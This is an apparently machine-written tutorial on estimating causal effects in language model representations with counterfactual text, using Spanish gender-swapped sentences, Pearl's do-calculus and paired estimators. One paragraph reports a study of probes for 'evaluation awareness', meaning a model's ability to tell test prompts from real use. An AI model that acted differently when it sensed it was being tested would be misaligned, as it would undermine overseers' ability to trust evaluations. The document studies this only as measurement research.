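# Measuring causal effects on language model representations with natural text

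## Why change the text to study a model's internals

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from very large amounts of text. As it processes a sentence, it computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for each word, called the word's representation. A researcher can find out how a property of the text affects these representations by changing the property, running the model again and comparing the vectors. The property might be the gender of a noun or the sentiment of a restaurant review. This reasoning comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to distinguish causes from associations. The main difficulty is changing one thing about a real sentence while leaving everything else as it was.

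Grammar supplies some of the cleanest cases. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, start from two Spanish sentences:

*El programador talentoso escribió el código.*

*La programadora talentosa escribió el código.*

Both sentences translate as "The talented programmer wrote the code", but the programmer is a man in the first and a woman in the second. Three words change because Spanish articles and adjectives agree with their noun in gender. The second *el* stays the same because it agrees with *código* (code). If the model's vector for *programador* differs from its vector for *programadora*, the topic can't explain the difference, because both sentences are about someone writing code.

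### From words to vectors

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a network design from 2017. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains how they work. The model first splits the text into tokens, many of which are whole words and others fragments. For example, GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Each token starts with its own vector. Components called attention heads then weigh the other tokens by their relevance to the current prediction and mix their vectors in those proportions. The model repeats this in each layer (GPT-3 has 96 layers, with 96 heads in each), so every token has a new vector after every layer.

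A Transformer's vector for a word depends on context, whereas older systems such as Word2Vec gave each word one fixed vector. Even *código*, which appears in both Spanish sentences, can have a different vector in each, because the model mixes in information from *programador* or *programadora*. GPT-style models use only earlier words as context, so their vector for *programador* can reflect *El* but not *talentoso*. BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, uses the words on both sides.

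### What an accurate probe leaves open

Researchers usually study what a representation contains by training a probe, a classifier that predicts some linguistic property from a model's representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). They collect sentences labelled for the property, run the model on them, save the vectors from one layer, train the classifier on some of these vectors and test it on the rest. If a probe for gender predicts well on the test sentences, the vectors hold enough information to recover gender.

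A probe might predict grammatical gender from a model's vectors even if gender itself did not shape them. Amini and colleagues give the example *La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés* ("The woman gave birth to 6 babies"). A reader would still guess the gender correctly if every mark of it were hidden, because the sentence is about childbirth. Feminine and masculine nouns appear in different contexts in ordinary text, so a probe that has picked up childbirth, or any other topic that occurs more often with one gender, will score well on gender. Its accuracy is compatible with vectors that encode the topic and almost nothing about grammatical gender. On vectors that summarise a whole sentence, the gender probes of Amini and colleagues scored above 90% on ordinary text, but only about 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing, on a set in which each sentence also had a gender-swapped version.

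In causal inference terms, topic is a confounder here. It influences both the property under study and the representation, so the two vary together. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates confounding with an online forum where posts with a female icon get fewer likes. The icon may cause this, or users who choose it may write more often about subjects that the forum's audience likes less.

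Text contains many confounders because a writer's choices are correlated. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that labels the sentiment of a news article about Donald Trump. The label may depend on his name or on the adjectives, and the name affects which adjectives the journalist picks. A correlation between the name and the label therefore doesn't show whether the classifier has a political bias.

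A recent case resembles the gender example. Several research groups had trained probes to tell test prompts from ordinary user requests, and had taken the probes' accuracy as evidence of "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. But test prompts usually look like tests, with multiple-choice options and fixed layouts. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, then had another model rewrite ordinary user requests in benchmark format. The probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without the layout, had almost no effect. When Devbunova trained a new probe on data in which both kinds of prompt came in both formats, the error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. This second result is weaker evidence than the first,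 because the new probe's test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts, and it may have learned some other feature of those collections.

Probes that predict how well a learner writes a foreign language seem to have a similar weakness. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that their average lead over a baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, on a standard measure of agreement with the assigned scores, when the test texts came from outside the training distribution. The paper attributes this to the probes relying on features such as language and topic.

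A standard check on probes addresses a different problem, memorisation. As Millière recounts, Hewitt and Liang (2019) shuffled the labels at random and retrained the probe. If the probe still does well, it must be memorising, and its original score means little. A probe that predicts gender from topic would easily pass this check, because the vectors do encode topic and topic does predict gender.

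### Intervening on the text

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three questions: whether A goes with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence that is enough to answer one question is not enough to answer the next, and a probe provides enough only for the first.

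Answering the second question requires an intervention, which sets the property to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. Changing the programmer in the sentence about the code to a woman is an intervention, but selecting feminine sentences from a corpus is not, because those sentences also mention childbirth more often. The edited sentence is a counterfactual text, a version in which one property differs and, ideally, everything else stays the same. It also helps answer the third question, which concerns what the model would have computed for this particular sentence if the property had been different.

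In medicine, the third question can't be answered directly because a patient either took the drug or did not, and nobody sees both outcomes. With a language model, a researcher can run the same model on both versions of a sentence and record every number it computes. But *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) points out that nobody can observe the text the writer would have produced had the one property been different. This hardly matters for the Spanish programmer, since grammar dictates almost every change. It matters a good deal for a restaurant review, because we can't know whether the writer would still have mentioned the dessert or the friendly waiter had the food been bad, so any counterfactual review is an approximation.

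Even a careful edit to a text changes more than the intended property. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that a model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence without changing the gender changed almost as many answers, 14.1%, so the first result alone is not good evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. Their explanation is that every edit changes both the intended property and the particular words that express it. Edits can still be useful, since a comparison with the same kind of baseline revealed a clear gender bias in a model that guesses people's occupations from biographies. Yang and colleagues measured answers, not internal vectors, but wording affects vectors too. *Programadora* may well be rarer than *programador* in the training text, and the model may split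 it into different tokens. Part of the difference between the two words' vectors could come from such off-target changes, meaning differences between a text and its counterfactual other than the intended one.

### From found text to edited activations

Some contrast is still necessary. Joshi and colleagues argue that nobody can test whether sentiment and topic vary independently without seeing one change while the other stays the same. Researchers get their contrasts from several sources, which differ in how much of the material the researchers have shaped themselves.

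Researchers who want the most natural text use passages exactly as they find them. Linzen and colleagues (2016), in a study that Millière describes, used sentences from Wikipedia to test whether a model preferred the right verb form after a subject like "The keys to the cabinet". To study a property such as sentiment, researchers can use matching, which pairs existing texts that differ in that property but are otherwise similar. Wu and colleagues do this with customers' unedited reviews from OpenTable, a restaurant booking site. They pair a review that praises the food with one that criticises it but has the same labels for service, noise and ambiance. The two reviews may still differ in length, in the dishes they mention and in anything else that isn't labelled.

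A researcher can take a real passage and change one feature of it. Amini and colleagues, for example, apply grammatical rules to sentences from Spanish corpora to change a noun and the words that agree with it, leaving the rest of each sentence as it was written.

Rules of this kind work for gender and number, which sit in identifiable word endings. The sentiment of a review is spread over the whole passage, so someone has to rewrite it. For CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews, crowdworkers were asked to make edits such as changing the verdict on the food from negative to positive, and they expanded 2,299 original reviews into 15,089 texts. Writing by hand is slow. Wu and colleagues drew 19,684 training pairs from the rewritten reviews, compared with 74,574 from matching. *CausaLM* (2020) described automatic rewriting as out of reach in most cases. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box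 NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) used a language model to do the rewriting, and treated matching as the other way of approximating a counterfactual.

Templates give tighter control. The researcher writes a frame, say *El/La ___ escribió el código*, and fills the slot with one profession after another. *BLiMP* (2019), a well-known test of English grammar, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs that a program generated from linguists' templates. Unlike the Spanish pair, each BLiMP pair contains one unacceptable sentence, and the test is whether the model gives the acceptable one the higher probability. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues that BLiMP's templates often yield sentences with little variety of structure and implausible meanings. Templates used for other purposes have the same weakness. Later benchmarks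 build their pairs in various ways. According to the survey in *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which introduces a Romanian test, SLING and RuBLiMP transform sentences from existing corpora, the Dutch BLiMP-NL combines ten handwritten pairs per set with 90 that are partly machine-made, and the Romanian pairs are all handwritten.

The last option is a representation-level intervention, in which the researcher leaves the text alone and changes the model's internal vectors (its activations) directly. All the methods above are input-level interventions or, with found text, substitutes for one. *CausaLM* is close to the representation-level approach. Because rewriting the Trump article without Trump was too hard, *CausaLM* trained a second copy of the model to "forget" a chosen concept while retaining related ones, then compared a classifier's predictions when it used each copy's representations.

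Researchers who edit a model's representations directly can choose exactly which vector to change and at which layer, which they can't do by editing a sentence. But they have less control over what the change contains. Amini and colleagues warn that it is often impossible to make sure that such an edit affects only the intended property, whereas anyone who reads Spanish can check an edit to the text, such as *programadora*.

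In this literature, a "naturalistic" counterfactual is usually one made by editing a sentence or passage from a real corpus, rather than by filling in a template. A stricter definition would admit only unedited text, and it has some merit because editing can produce sentences that few writers would. For example, the rules of Amini and colleagues turn the sentence about the six babies into *El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés*, in which a man gives birth. The researchers accept such sentences on purpose, because they aim to break the link between gender and meaning.

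### Effects on a representation and effects of it

Comparing the two Spanish sentences measures how gender changes a vector. It doesn't show whether that vector affects the model's output, though writers on the subject often conflate the two. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction between represented and used information one of its principles, and cites a parallel from neuroscience. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

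A language model may make little use of information at the layer where a probe reads it best. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play both parts in 28 conversations about planning a research project. The characters ranged from high-school student to professor and never stated their credentials. A probe for the partner's level of expertise did best at layer 8 of 80, with an accuracy of 0.79 where chance is 0.25, and was close to chance by layer 40. Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of conversations that differed in one participant's expertise, added the difference between their vectors at a single layer, and measured how much of it reached the last layer, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The result was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. The study covers one model and a small set of artificial conversations, and the exact layers probably mean little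 for other models, but it is enough to show that a probe's accuracy at a layer can be a poor guide to how much the model uses the information there.

Editing a text and comparing vectors therefore cannot, alone, show that the model uses what changed. Looking at the output after the same edit, as Yang and colleagues did with the medical questions, doesn't help either, because the edit affects the output through every path in the network at once. Isolating one vector's contribution requires changing that vector while keeping the text fixed. Researchers most often do this with activation patching, which copies a vector from the model's run on one text into its run on another.

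Suppose the Spanish sentence continues with *y estaba* ("and was") and the model has to predict either *cansado* or *cansada*, the masculine and feminine forms of "tired". Even if the vector for *programadora* differs greatly from the one for *programador*, the model may take the gender from *La* or *talentosa* instead.

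## The causal model and the quantity being estimated

Subtracting the vector for *programadora* from the vector for *programador* gives the effect of gender in one sentence. Researchers usually want the effect across a whole corpus, so they have to average over many sentences without letting topics like childbirth distort the result. Amini and colleagues work out how to do this with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A can influence B.

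### The graph

The graph starts with U, the meaning that the writer wants to convey. Nobody observes U, but it influences three things that end up in the text:

- L is the lemma of the noun under study, meaning the dictionary word without its gender or number. *Programador* and *programadora* have the same lemma.
- M is the grammatical feature of that noun that the researcher wants to change, in this case gender.
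- Z is the context, which covers the writer's other choices. In the programmer sentence these include the verb *escribir* and the noun *código*, with its own gender and number.

There is also an arrow from L to M, because for many nouns the lemma settles the gender. L, M and Z together determine F, the actual word forms in the sentence. F then determines R, the representation, since the model computes the same vector every time it runs on the same words. In symbols:

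$$U \to L, \quad U \to M, \quad U \to Z, \quad L \to M, \quad (L, M, Z) \to F \to R$$

*El* and *talentoso* take their gender from *programador*, so Amini and colleagues treat their gendered forms as consequences of M, not as part of Z. They find the words that M affects using the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The effect of gender on the noun's vector therefore includes any influence from the changed article and adjective. Isolating the effect of the noun's ending would require a different causal graph.

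Pearl stresses in *Causal inference in statistics* that the assumptions of such a graph lie in its missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out an influence, while an arrow that is present allows for one that may be zero. The most debatable missing arrow here is the one from M to Z. Leaving it out means assuming that the noun's gender has no influence of its own on the rest of the sentence, apart from agreement.

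Some linguists and psychologists would dispute that. The neo-Whorfian hypothesis holds that the grammatical gender of a word like "bridge" affects how speakers describe bridges. *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (2023) tested this on Wikipedia text. The gender of nouns for inanimate things correlated with the adjectives writers used, but the effect was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for the noun's meaning. This is decent support for leaving out the arrow from M to Z, though a null result can't exclude a small effect, and the study didn't cover nouns for people. Writers may well describe women and men differently, but the graph already allows for this through U, since the writer's idea of the person influences both the gender and the adjectives. If the arrow did exist, an experiment that held Z fixed would miss the part of gender's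 effect that runs through the choice of other words.

### Setting the gender

Pearl's notation for an intervention that sets M to feminine is do(M = feminine). In this graph, the intervention deletes the arrows from U to M and from L to M. The writer's meaning still shapes the lemma and the context, but gender no longer depends on either the meaning or the lemma.

The same operation has a simple form in probabilities. Before the intervention, the chance of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each step in the graph:

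$$P(u, \ell, z, m, f) = P(u)\,P(\ell, z \mid u)\,P(m \mid u, \ell)\,P(f \mid m, \ell, z)$$

The intervention drops the factor for M and puts "feminine" wherever m remains:

$$P(u, \ell, z, f \mid do(M = \text{fem})) = P(u)\,P(\ell, z \mid u)\,P(f \mid \text{fem}, \ell, z)$$

The factor P(u) is the same in both lines, so the intervention doesn't change how often writers intend each meaning. Childbirth, for example, is as common a topic after the intervention as before. Selecting feminine sentences from a corpus would instead change the distribution of meanings to P(u | M = fem), in which childbirth is more common.

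### The effect in one sentence and on average

Let r(m, ℓ, z) be the vector that the model computes for a noun with gender m and lemma ℓ in context z. The individual treatment effect (ITE) is

$$\Delta(\ell, z) = r(\text{masc}, \ell, z) - r(\text{fem}, \ell, z)$$

This is a vector with as many entries as the representation, so it has a direction as well as a size. Amini and colleagues subtract feminine from masculine, and reversing the order would only flip its sign.

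The average treatment effect (ATE) is the difference between two averages over a population of sentences. In one, an intervention has made every noun under study masculine, and in the other, feminine:

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}[R \mid do(M = \text{masc})] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid do(M = \text{fem})]$$

Here 𝔼 stands for the average over the population. A corpus does not give these two averages directly, because the writers' meanings have influenced the genders in it. The remaining step is to rewrite the averages without the do operator.

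Pearl's back-door criterion provides a way. A back-door path is a route through the graph from the treatment to the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. Such routes carry associations that the treatment did not cause. A set of variables is enough to adjust for if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that the treatment itself affects. A variable in the set blocks a path if one of the path's arrows leaves that variable. (Where two arrows on a path meet head to head, the rule is different, but none of the back-door paths here has such a meeting point.)

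Amini and colleagues name two back-door paths from gender to the representation:

- M ← U → Z → F → R runs through the context. A writer who has childbirth in mind is likely to use both a feminine noun and the word *bebés*, and *bebés* also affects the noun's vector.
- M ← U → L → F → R runs through the choice of noun. The writer's meaning influences both which noun appears and which gender it has, so masculine and feminine sentences tend to contain different nouns.

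Conditioning on Z means comparing only sentences with the same context. This blocks the path through the context, because the arrow into F starts at Z. Conditioning on L also blocks the path through the choice of noun, for the same reason. M does not affect L or Z, so together L and Z satisfy the criterion.

The arrow from L to M creates two back-door paths that the published proof doesn't list: M ← L → F → R and M ← L ← U → Z → F → R. Conditioning on L blocks both, so the proof's conclusion still holds.

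Adjusting for L and Z means averaging over them with the frequencies that they have in the whole population:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid do(M = m)] = \sum_{\ell, z} P(\ell, z)\, r(m, \ell, z)$$

Subtracting the feminine version from the masculine one gives

$$\psi = \sum_{\ell, z} P(\ell, z)\, \Delta(\ell, z) = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(L, Z)]$$

so the ATE is the mean of the individual effects. The probability formula for do leads to the same place: summing P(u)P(ℓ, z | u) over all meanings u gives P(ℓ, z).

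The unobserved U no longer appears. Pearl shows that adjusting for the direct causes of a treatment is always sufficient to estimate its effect, but one direct cause of gender here is the writer's intention, which no one can measure. L and Z can replace it because the model receives only the words, so anything the writer had in mind that didn't affect the text can't affect the vector. A medical researcher rarely has this advantage, since a patient's unrecorded habits can affect both the treatment and the recovery.

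### Two ways to estimate it

The naive estimator skips the adjustment. It averages the vectors of the masculine nouns in a corpus, and subtracts the average for the feminine nouns:

$$\hat\psi_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{masc}}} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{masc}} r(\text{masc}, \ell_i, z_i) - \frac{1}{n_{\text{fem}}} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{fem}} r(\text{fem}, \ell_i, z_i)$$

Suppose for simplicity that a representation is a single number. It is 1 for a masculine noun and 0 for a feminine noun, and we add 2 for either gender if the noun occurs in a sentence about sports. Suppose also that 80% of masculine nouns and 30% of feminine nouns occur in such sentences.

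| Context | Masculine value | Feminine value | Share of masculine nouns | Share of feminine nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 3 | 2 | 80% | 30% |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 20% | 70% |

The masculine average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, and the feminine average is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.6. The naive estimate is therefore 2.0, but changing a noun's gender changes the value by only 1.0 in either context. The other 1.0 comes from sports, which adds 2 to the value and is 50 percentage points more common among the masculine nouns. A larger corpus would only give a more precise estimate of 2.0. If the sports percentages for the two genders were swapped, both averages would be 1.6 and the naive estimate would be zero, although the effect of gender would still be 1.0.

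In general, the value that the naive estimator approaches has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \text{masc}]}_{\text{effect in the masculine sentences}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[r(\text{fem}, L, Z) \mid \text{masc}] - \mathbb{E}[r(\text{fem}, L, Z) \mid \text{fem}]}_{\text{difference that would remain if every noun were feminine}}$$

In the example these are 1.0 and 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. Amini and colleagues call the total the average correlational effect.

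The same problem arises outside grammar. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models, which score language models' answers during training. If the negative answers in a test set also contain more typos, comparing the average scores of positive and negative answers mixes the effects of sentiment and typos. A reward model that ignores sentiment could then appear to respond strongly to it.

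In the toy example there is a simple fix. Comparing masculine with feminine nouns within sports sentences, and again within the others, gives 1.0 both times. This works because there are only two contexts and each contains both genders. The real Z is everything else in the sentence, and most sentences of any length occur once, so the corpus has no feminine counterpart to compare with a given masculine sentence. The paired estimator of Amini and colleagues creates the counterpart by editing the sentence. For each of the n sentences it subtracts the feminine version's vector from the masculine version's, whichever of the two was the original:

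$$\hat\psi_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, r(\text{masc}, \ell_i, z_i) - r(\text{fem}, \ell_i, z_i) \,\right]$$

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it equals the ATE on average over repeated samples, under two conditions. Each noun and context in the corpus must be a draw from the target population's P(ℓ, z), and every edit must produce exactly the sentence that the other gender would have produced with the same noun and context. If the edits are correct, the bracket for sentence i is the individual effect Δ(ℓᵢ, zᵢ). If the sentences come from the target population, the expected value of each bracket is ψ. Then

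$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\psi_{\text{paired}}] = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[\Delta(\ell_i, z_i)] = \frac{1}{n} \cdot n\psi = \psi$$

The proof doesn't require equal numbers of masculine and feminine originals, because every sentence contributes both versions. It doesn't require independent sentences either, although twenty sentences from one news article will estimate the effect less precisely than twenty from different articles. In the toy example, a single pair gives 1.0 because the contribution of sports cancels within the pair.

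### When the edits are wrong

The estimator assumes that the edits are correct, which is a strong assumption. Suppose a faulty edit adds an error e to the vector of the edited sentence. The estimator subtracts the feminine version's vector from the masculine version's, so the error enters as −e if the original was masculine and as +e if it was feminine. An error common to all edits, such as a shift in the model's representation of any slightly unnatural sentence, would cancel out in a corpus with equal numbers of each gender.

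Real corpora are rarely so balanced. The training and development portions of AnCora, one of the two Spanish corpora that Amini and colleagues use, contain 1,029 masculine nouns suitable for the gender edit and 203 feminine ones. With those proportions, an error e shared by both directions of the edit would shift the estimate by about −0.67e. Amini and colleagues repeated their analysis on a balanced version of the data and got similar results, which makes a large error of this kind unlikely. Errors that differ between the two directions could remain even in balanced data.

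More fundamentally, there may be no single correct edit. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) illustrates this with a heart transplant for the god Zeus. If he might survive with Asclepios as the surgeon but die with Hygieia, the effect of a transplant on him has no definite value until someone specifies the surgeon. Epidemiologists use the term "treatment variation irrelevance" for the assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same outcome. Yang and colleagues argue that edits to prompts violate this assumption. An English medical question can state a patient's gender in a label or convey it through pronouns, and a model may respond differently to each.

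Grammar determines nearly every change needed to switch gender in Spanish, so this objection mostly concerns concepts like the sentiment of a review. An average over edited reviews is an effect of the particular rewrites that the researcher happened to obtain.

### Nouns whose gender cannot change

The Spanish noun *puente* ("bridge") is masculine and has no feminine form, so r(fem, *puente*, z) and the individual effect are undefined. Replacing *puente* with a feminine noun such as *pasarela* ("footbridge") would also change the lemma, so the comparison would mix the effect of gender with the effect of referring to a different thing.

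The condition that fails here is positivity, also called overlap. Every value of the treatment must have a probability above zero in every situation that occurs in the population:

$$P(M = m \mid L = \ell, Z = z) > 0 \quad \text{for each gender } m$$

Hernán and Robins give the example of doctors who transplant a heart into every patient in critical condition. The data then contain no untreated critical patients, so they cannot show how such patients would have fared without the operation. *Puente* has the same problem. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) distinguishes this problem, which no amount of data can fix, from a milder one in which both treatments are possible but a detailed description of the text is almost enough to predict which one occurred. In the milder case, the effect can still be estimated, but less precisely.

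Positivity only has to hold within the population of interest, so the usual remedy is to choose a narrower population. Amini and colleagues study gender only in animate nouns, such as those for people. This leaves much less data. They found 1,232 nouns for gender and 21,294 for number in the same portions of AnCora, since most nouns of any kind have both a singular and a plural.

The gender of a noun like *programadora* usually indicates that the person is a woman. Editing an animate noun therefore changes both a grammatical category and a fact about the person, and the ATE can't separate the effects of the two. Inanimate nouns like *puente* ("bridge") have grammatical gender without the social meaning, but they can't be edited.

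*Madre* ("mother") and *padre* ("father") are a borderline case because, strictly, they are separate words, each with a fixed gender. Amini and colleagues treat them as two forms of a hypothetical shared lemma meaning parenthood. This convention is reasonable, but the difference between the two words' vectors presumably includes much that a model has learned about mothers and fathers beyond grammatical gender.

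*The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* could study inanimate nouns because it conditions on a representation of the noun's meaning and not on the noun itself. Nouns with similar meanings can have different genders, such as the feminine *mesa* ("table") and the masculine *escritorio* ("desk"). But because the comparison is between different nouns, any difference in meaning that the representation misses becomes a confounder.

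Positivity is also doubtful for *El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés* ("The man gave birth to 6 babies"). The sentence is grammatical, so a researcher can write it and the model will compute a vector for it. But almost no one would write it spontaneously, and the vector reflects how the model handles a very unusual sentence. Editing thus lets researchers measure effects for combinations that a corpus would almost never contain. Those combinations are still atypical of the language, so a researcher who cares only about ordinary text might reasonably leave them out.

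### An average over which texts?

In the toy example, gender had the same effect in every context. Suppose instead that it changes the representation by 2 in sports sentences and by 0 elsewhere. As before, 80% of sentences with masculine nouns and 30% of those with feminine nouns are about sports, so the average effects in the two groups are 1.6 and 0.6. If the corpus has equal numbers of each, the ATE is 1.1. If it has five masculine nouns for every feminine one, roughly the ratio in AnCora, the ATE is about 1.4. In a sports newspaper it would be 2.0. Each figure is correct for its own population. Hernán and Robins therefore say that a treatment has no single causal effect, only an effect in a population with a particular make-up.

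With masculine as the treatment, statisticians call 1.6 the effect on the treated and 0.6 the effect on the untreated. Reber and colleagues found that these two effects can differ substantially for reward models, and they compute the ATE as a weighted average of them. They advise choosing among the three based on the question being asked.

In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) make the choice of population part of how they define an isolated effect. This is the average effect of one attribute of a text when the rest of the text follows the same chosen distribution with and without the attribute. The distribution can be that of the whole corpus or only of texts that have the attribute. They contrast this with the natural effect, in which the rest of the text varies with the attribute as it usually does. Humour in film scripts, for example, tends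 to come with positive emotion, so its natural effect includes the effect of that emotion. The naive estimator corresponds to the natural effect, so it is suitable for measuring how the vectors of masculine and feminine sentences differ in practice, but not for isolating what gender contributes.

A study that generates sentences by filling slots in templates can also use the paired estimator, and the proof above applies, but with the templates as the population. Amini and colleagues call the result biased because they want to estimate the effect in naturally occurring Spanish. The bias disappears if the individual effects are the same everywhere, and it may be harmless in a study of one particular construction.

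*Text-Transport* (2023) presents a method for carrying an effect over from one population of texts to another. The method requires that any text that could occur in the new population could also occur in the old one. The paper says that technical manuals and Shakespeare are probably too different to meet this requirement. A set of templates with nearly identical structures seems a poor starting population for the same reason.

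### What the average hides

Hernán and Robins imagine twenty members of Zeus's family and list whether each would die with a heart transplant and without one. The transplant would kill six who would otherwise live, save six who would otherwise die, and make no difference to the other eight. The average effect is zero, although the transplant changes the outcome for twelve of the twenty. It raises the risk of death by 20 percentage points among the women and lowers it by the same amount among the men.

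With vectors, effects can cancel in some directions and add up in others. Suppose a representation has two entries, and that switching a noun from feminine to masculine changes it by (1, 1) in half the sentences and by (1, −1) in the rest. The ATE is (1, 0). No individual sentence changes that way, and the second entry seems unrelated to gender though it changes every time. A simple identity measures how much has been lost:

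$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 = \lVert \psi \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta - \psi \rVert^2$$

The average squared length of the individual effects equals the squared length of the ATE plus the spread of the effects around it. In this example the three terms are 2, 1 and 1, so the ATE accounts for half of the total.

Medical researchers can't compute this spread from a trial, but a researcher with edited sentences has both vectors for every sentence and can report the spread along with the average.

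The spread matters when someone uses the average. A steering vector is typically the average difference between a model's activations on contrasting texts. Researchers add it to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the individual differences point in similar directions. Their mean is a poor approximation to any of them when their directions differ.

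Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found comparable variation in the effects of a model's internal components on its output. They recommend treating a component's effect as a random variable rather than a fixed property of the component, because the effects differed so much from one input to the next. Their results don't show that the effect of gender on a noun's vector is equally variable. Gender marking is among the most regular features of language, so its effects may well be more uniform than most.

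## Editing real sentences by grammatical rule

The paired estimator needs a second version of every sentence that differs only in gender. Amini and colleagues wrote a program that produces this version from the sentence's dependency tree. In *El programador talentoso escribió el código*, the verb *escribió* is at the top of the tree. *Programador* and *código* depend on it, *El* and *talentoso* depend on *programador*, and the second *el* depends on *código*.

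The program parses the sentence to get this tree, then walks through it depth first, following one branch to its end before starting the next. It marks the noun under study as the focus and reinflects it, replacing it with another form of the same lemma. It then changes the words that must agree with the focus noun. These can be determiners (such as articles), adjectives, copulas (linking verbs such as *estar*, "to be") and the main verb.

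| Word | Depends on | After a gender edit | After a number edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| El | programador | La | Los |
| programador | escribió | programadora | programadores |
| talentoso | programador | talentosa | talentosos |
| escribió | (top of the tree) | escribió | escribieron |
| el | código | el | el |
| código | escribió | código | código |

The *el* in *el código* stays because it depends on *código*, which is not the focus. A program that replaced every *el* with *la* would produce the ungrammatical *la código*. The verb changes only in the number edit, since *escribió* marks number but not gender.

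Sentences with a copula need an extra step. In *El programador estaba cansado* ("The programmer was tired"), the usual annotation scheme puts the adjective *cansado* at the top of the tree, with both *programador* and *estaba* depending on it. A change to the noun therefore has to pass up to *cansado* and, if it is a change of number, down to *estaba* as well.

### An earlier, learned version

This kind of editing began as a way to reduce gender stereotypes in language models. For English, researchers had added copies of training sentences with words like *he* and *she* swapped. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, point out that such swaps fail in languages where other words must agree with the noun's gender. Changing only the noun in *el ingeniero experto* ("the skilled engineer")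 gives the ungrammatical *el ingeniera experto*.

Their program analyses the sentence, changes the gender tag of one noun, infers which other tags must change, and generates the new word forms. Amini and colleagues wrote rules for the third step, whereas Zmigrod and colleagues trained a Markov random field, a model that scores a whole set of tags by multiplying scores for its parts:

$$P(m_1, \dots, m_n) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i(m_i) \times \prod_{\text{links } i \to j} \psi(m_i, m_j)$$

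mᵢ is the grammatical tag of word i. The first product runs over the n words of the sentence and the second over the links in its dependency tree. The factor ψ scores how well the tags of two linked words fit together, given their parts of speech and the type of link. The model learns ψ from treebanks, which are corpora annotated with dependency trees. The factor φᵢ equals α, a number above 1, if word i keeps its original tag, and 1 otherwise. This discourages needless changes.

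Applied to the programmer sentence, the model has to choose between *El* and *La* once the noun is feminine. Keeping *El* scores α · ψ(masc, fem), and changing it scores ψ(fem, fem), so the article changes if

$$\frac{\psi(\text{fem}, \text{fem})}{\psi(\text{masc}, \text{fem})} > \alpha$$

Spanish articles agree with their nouns, so the ratio on the left should be large. The second *el* should not change because *código* is still masculine.

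Zmigrod and colleagues tested the model on 136 Spanish sentences that native speakers had edited by hand. It found 74% of the tags that needed to change, and 93% of its changes were right. A baseline with hand-coded links from nouns to articles and adjectives got 97% of its changes right but found only 51% of the necessary ones. For a measurement, missed changes are as bad as wrong ones, because either can leave a sentence ungrammatical. The main advantage of handwritten rules is that a researcher can trace a mistake to the rule that caused it and fix it.

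Neither approach can get all the information it needs from the tree. Zmigrod and colleagues give the example *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and a writer"), where changing the gender of *ingeniero* doesn't necessarily change *escritor*. Two nouns joined by "and" often have different genders, and the tree doesn't show that these two describe the same person. Choosing the focus noun can also go wrong. For example, *alemán* can mean a German man or the German language, and only the first has a feminine counterpart.

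Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, reused the learned model but added rules to it. In French and Italian it rarely marked articles for change, so they marked every determiner that depended on the focus noun. The model that generated word forms often left the noun unchanged, so they looked up nouns and determiners in a dictionary instead.

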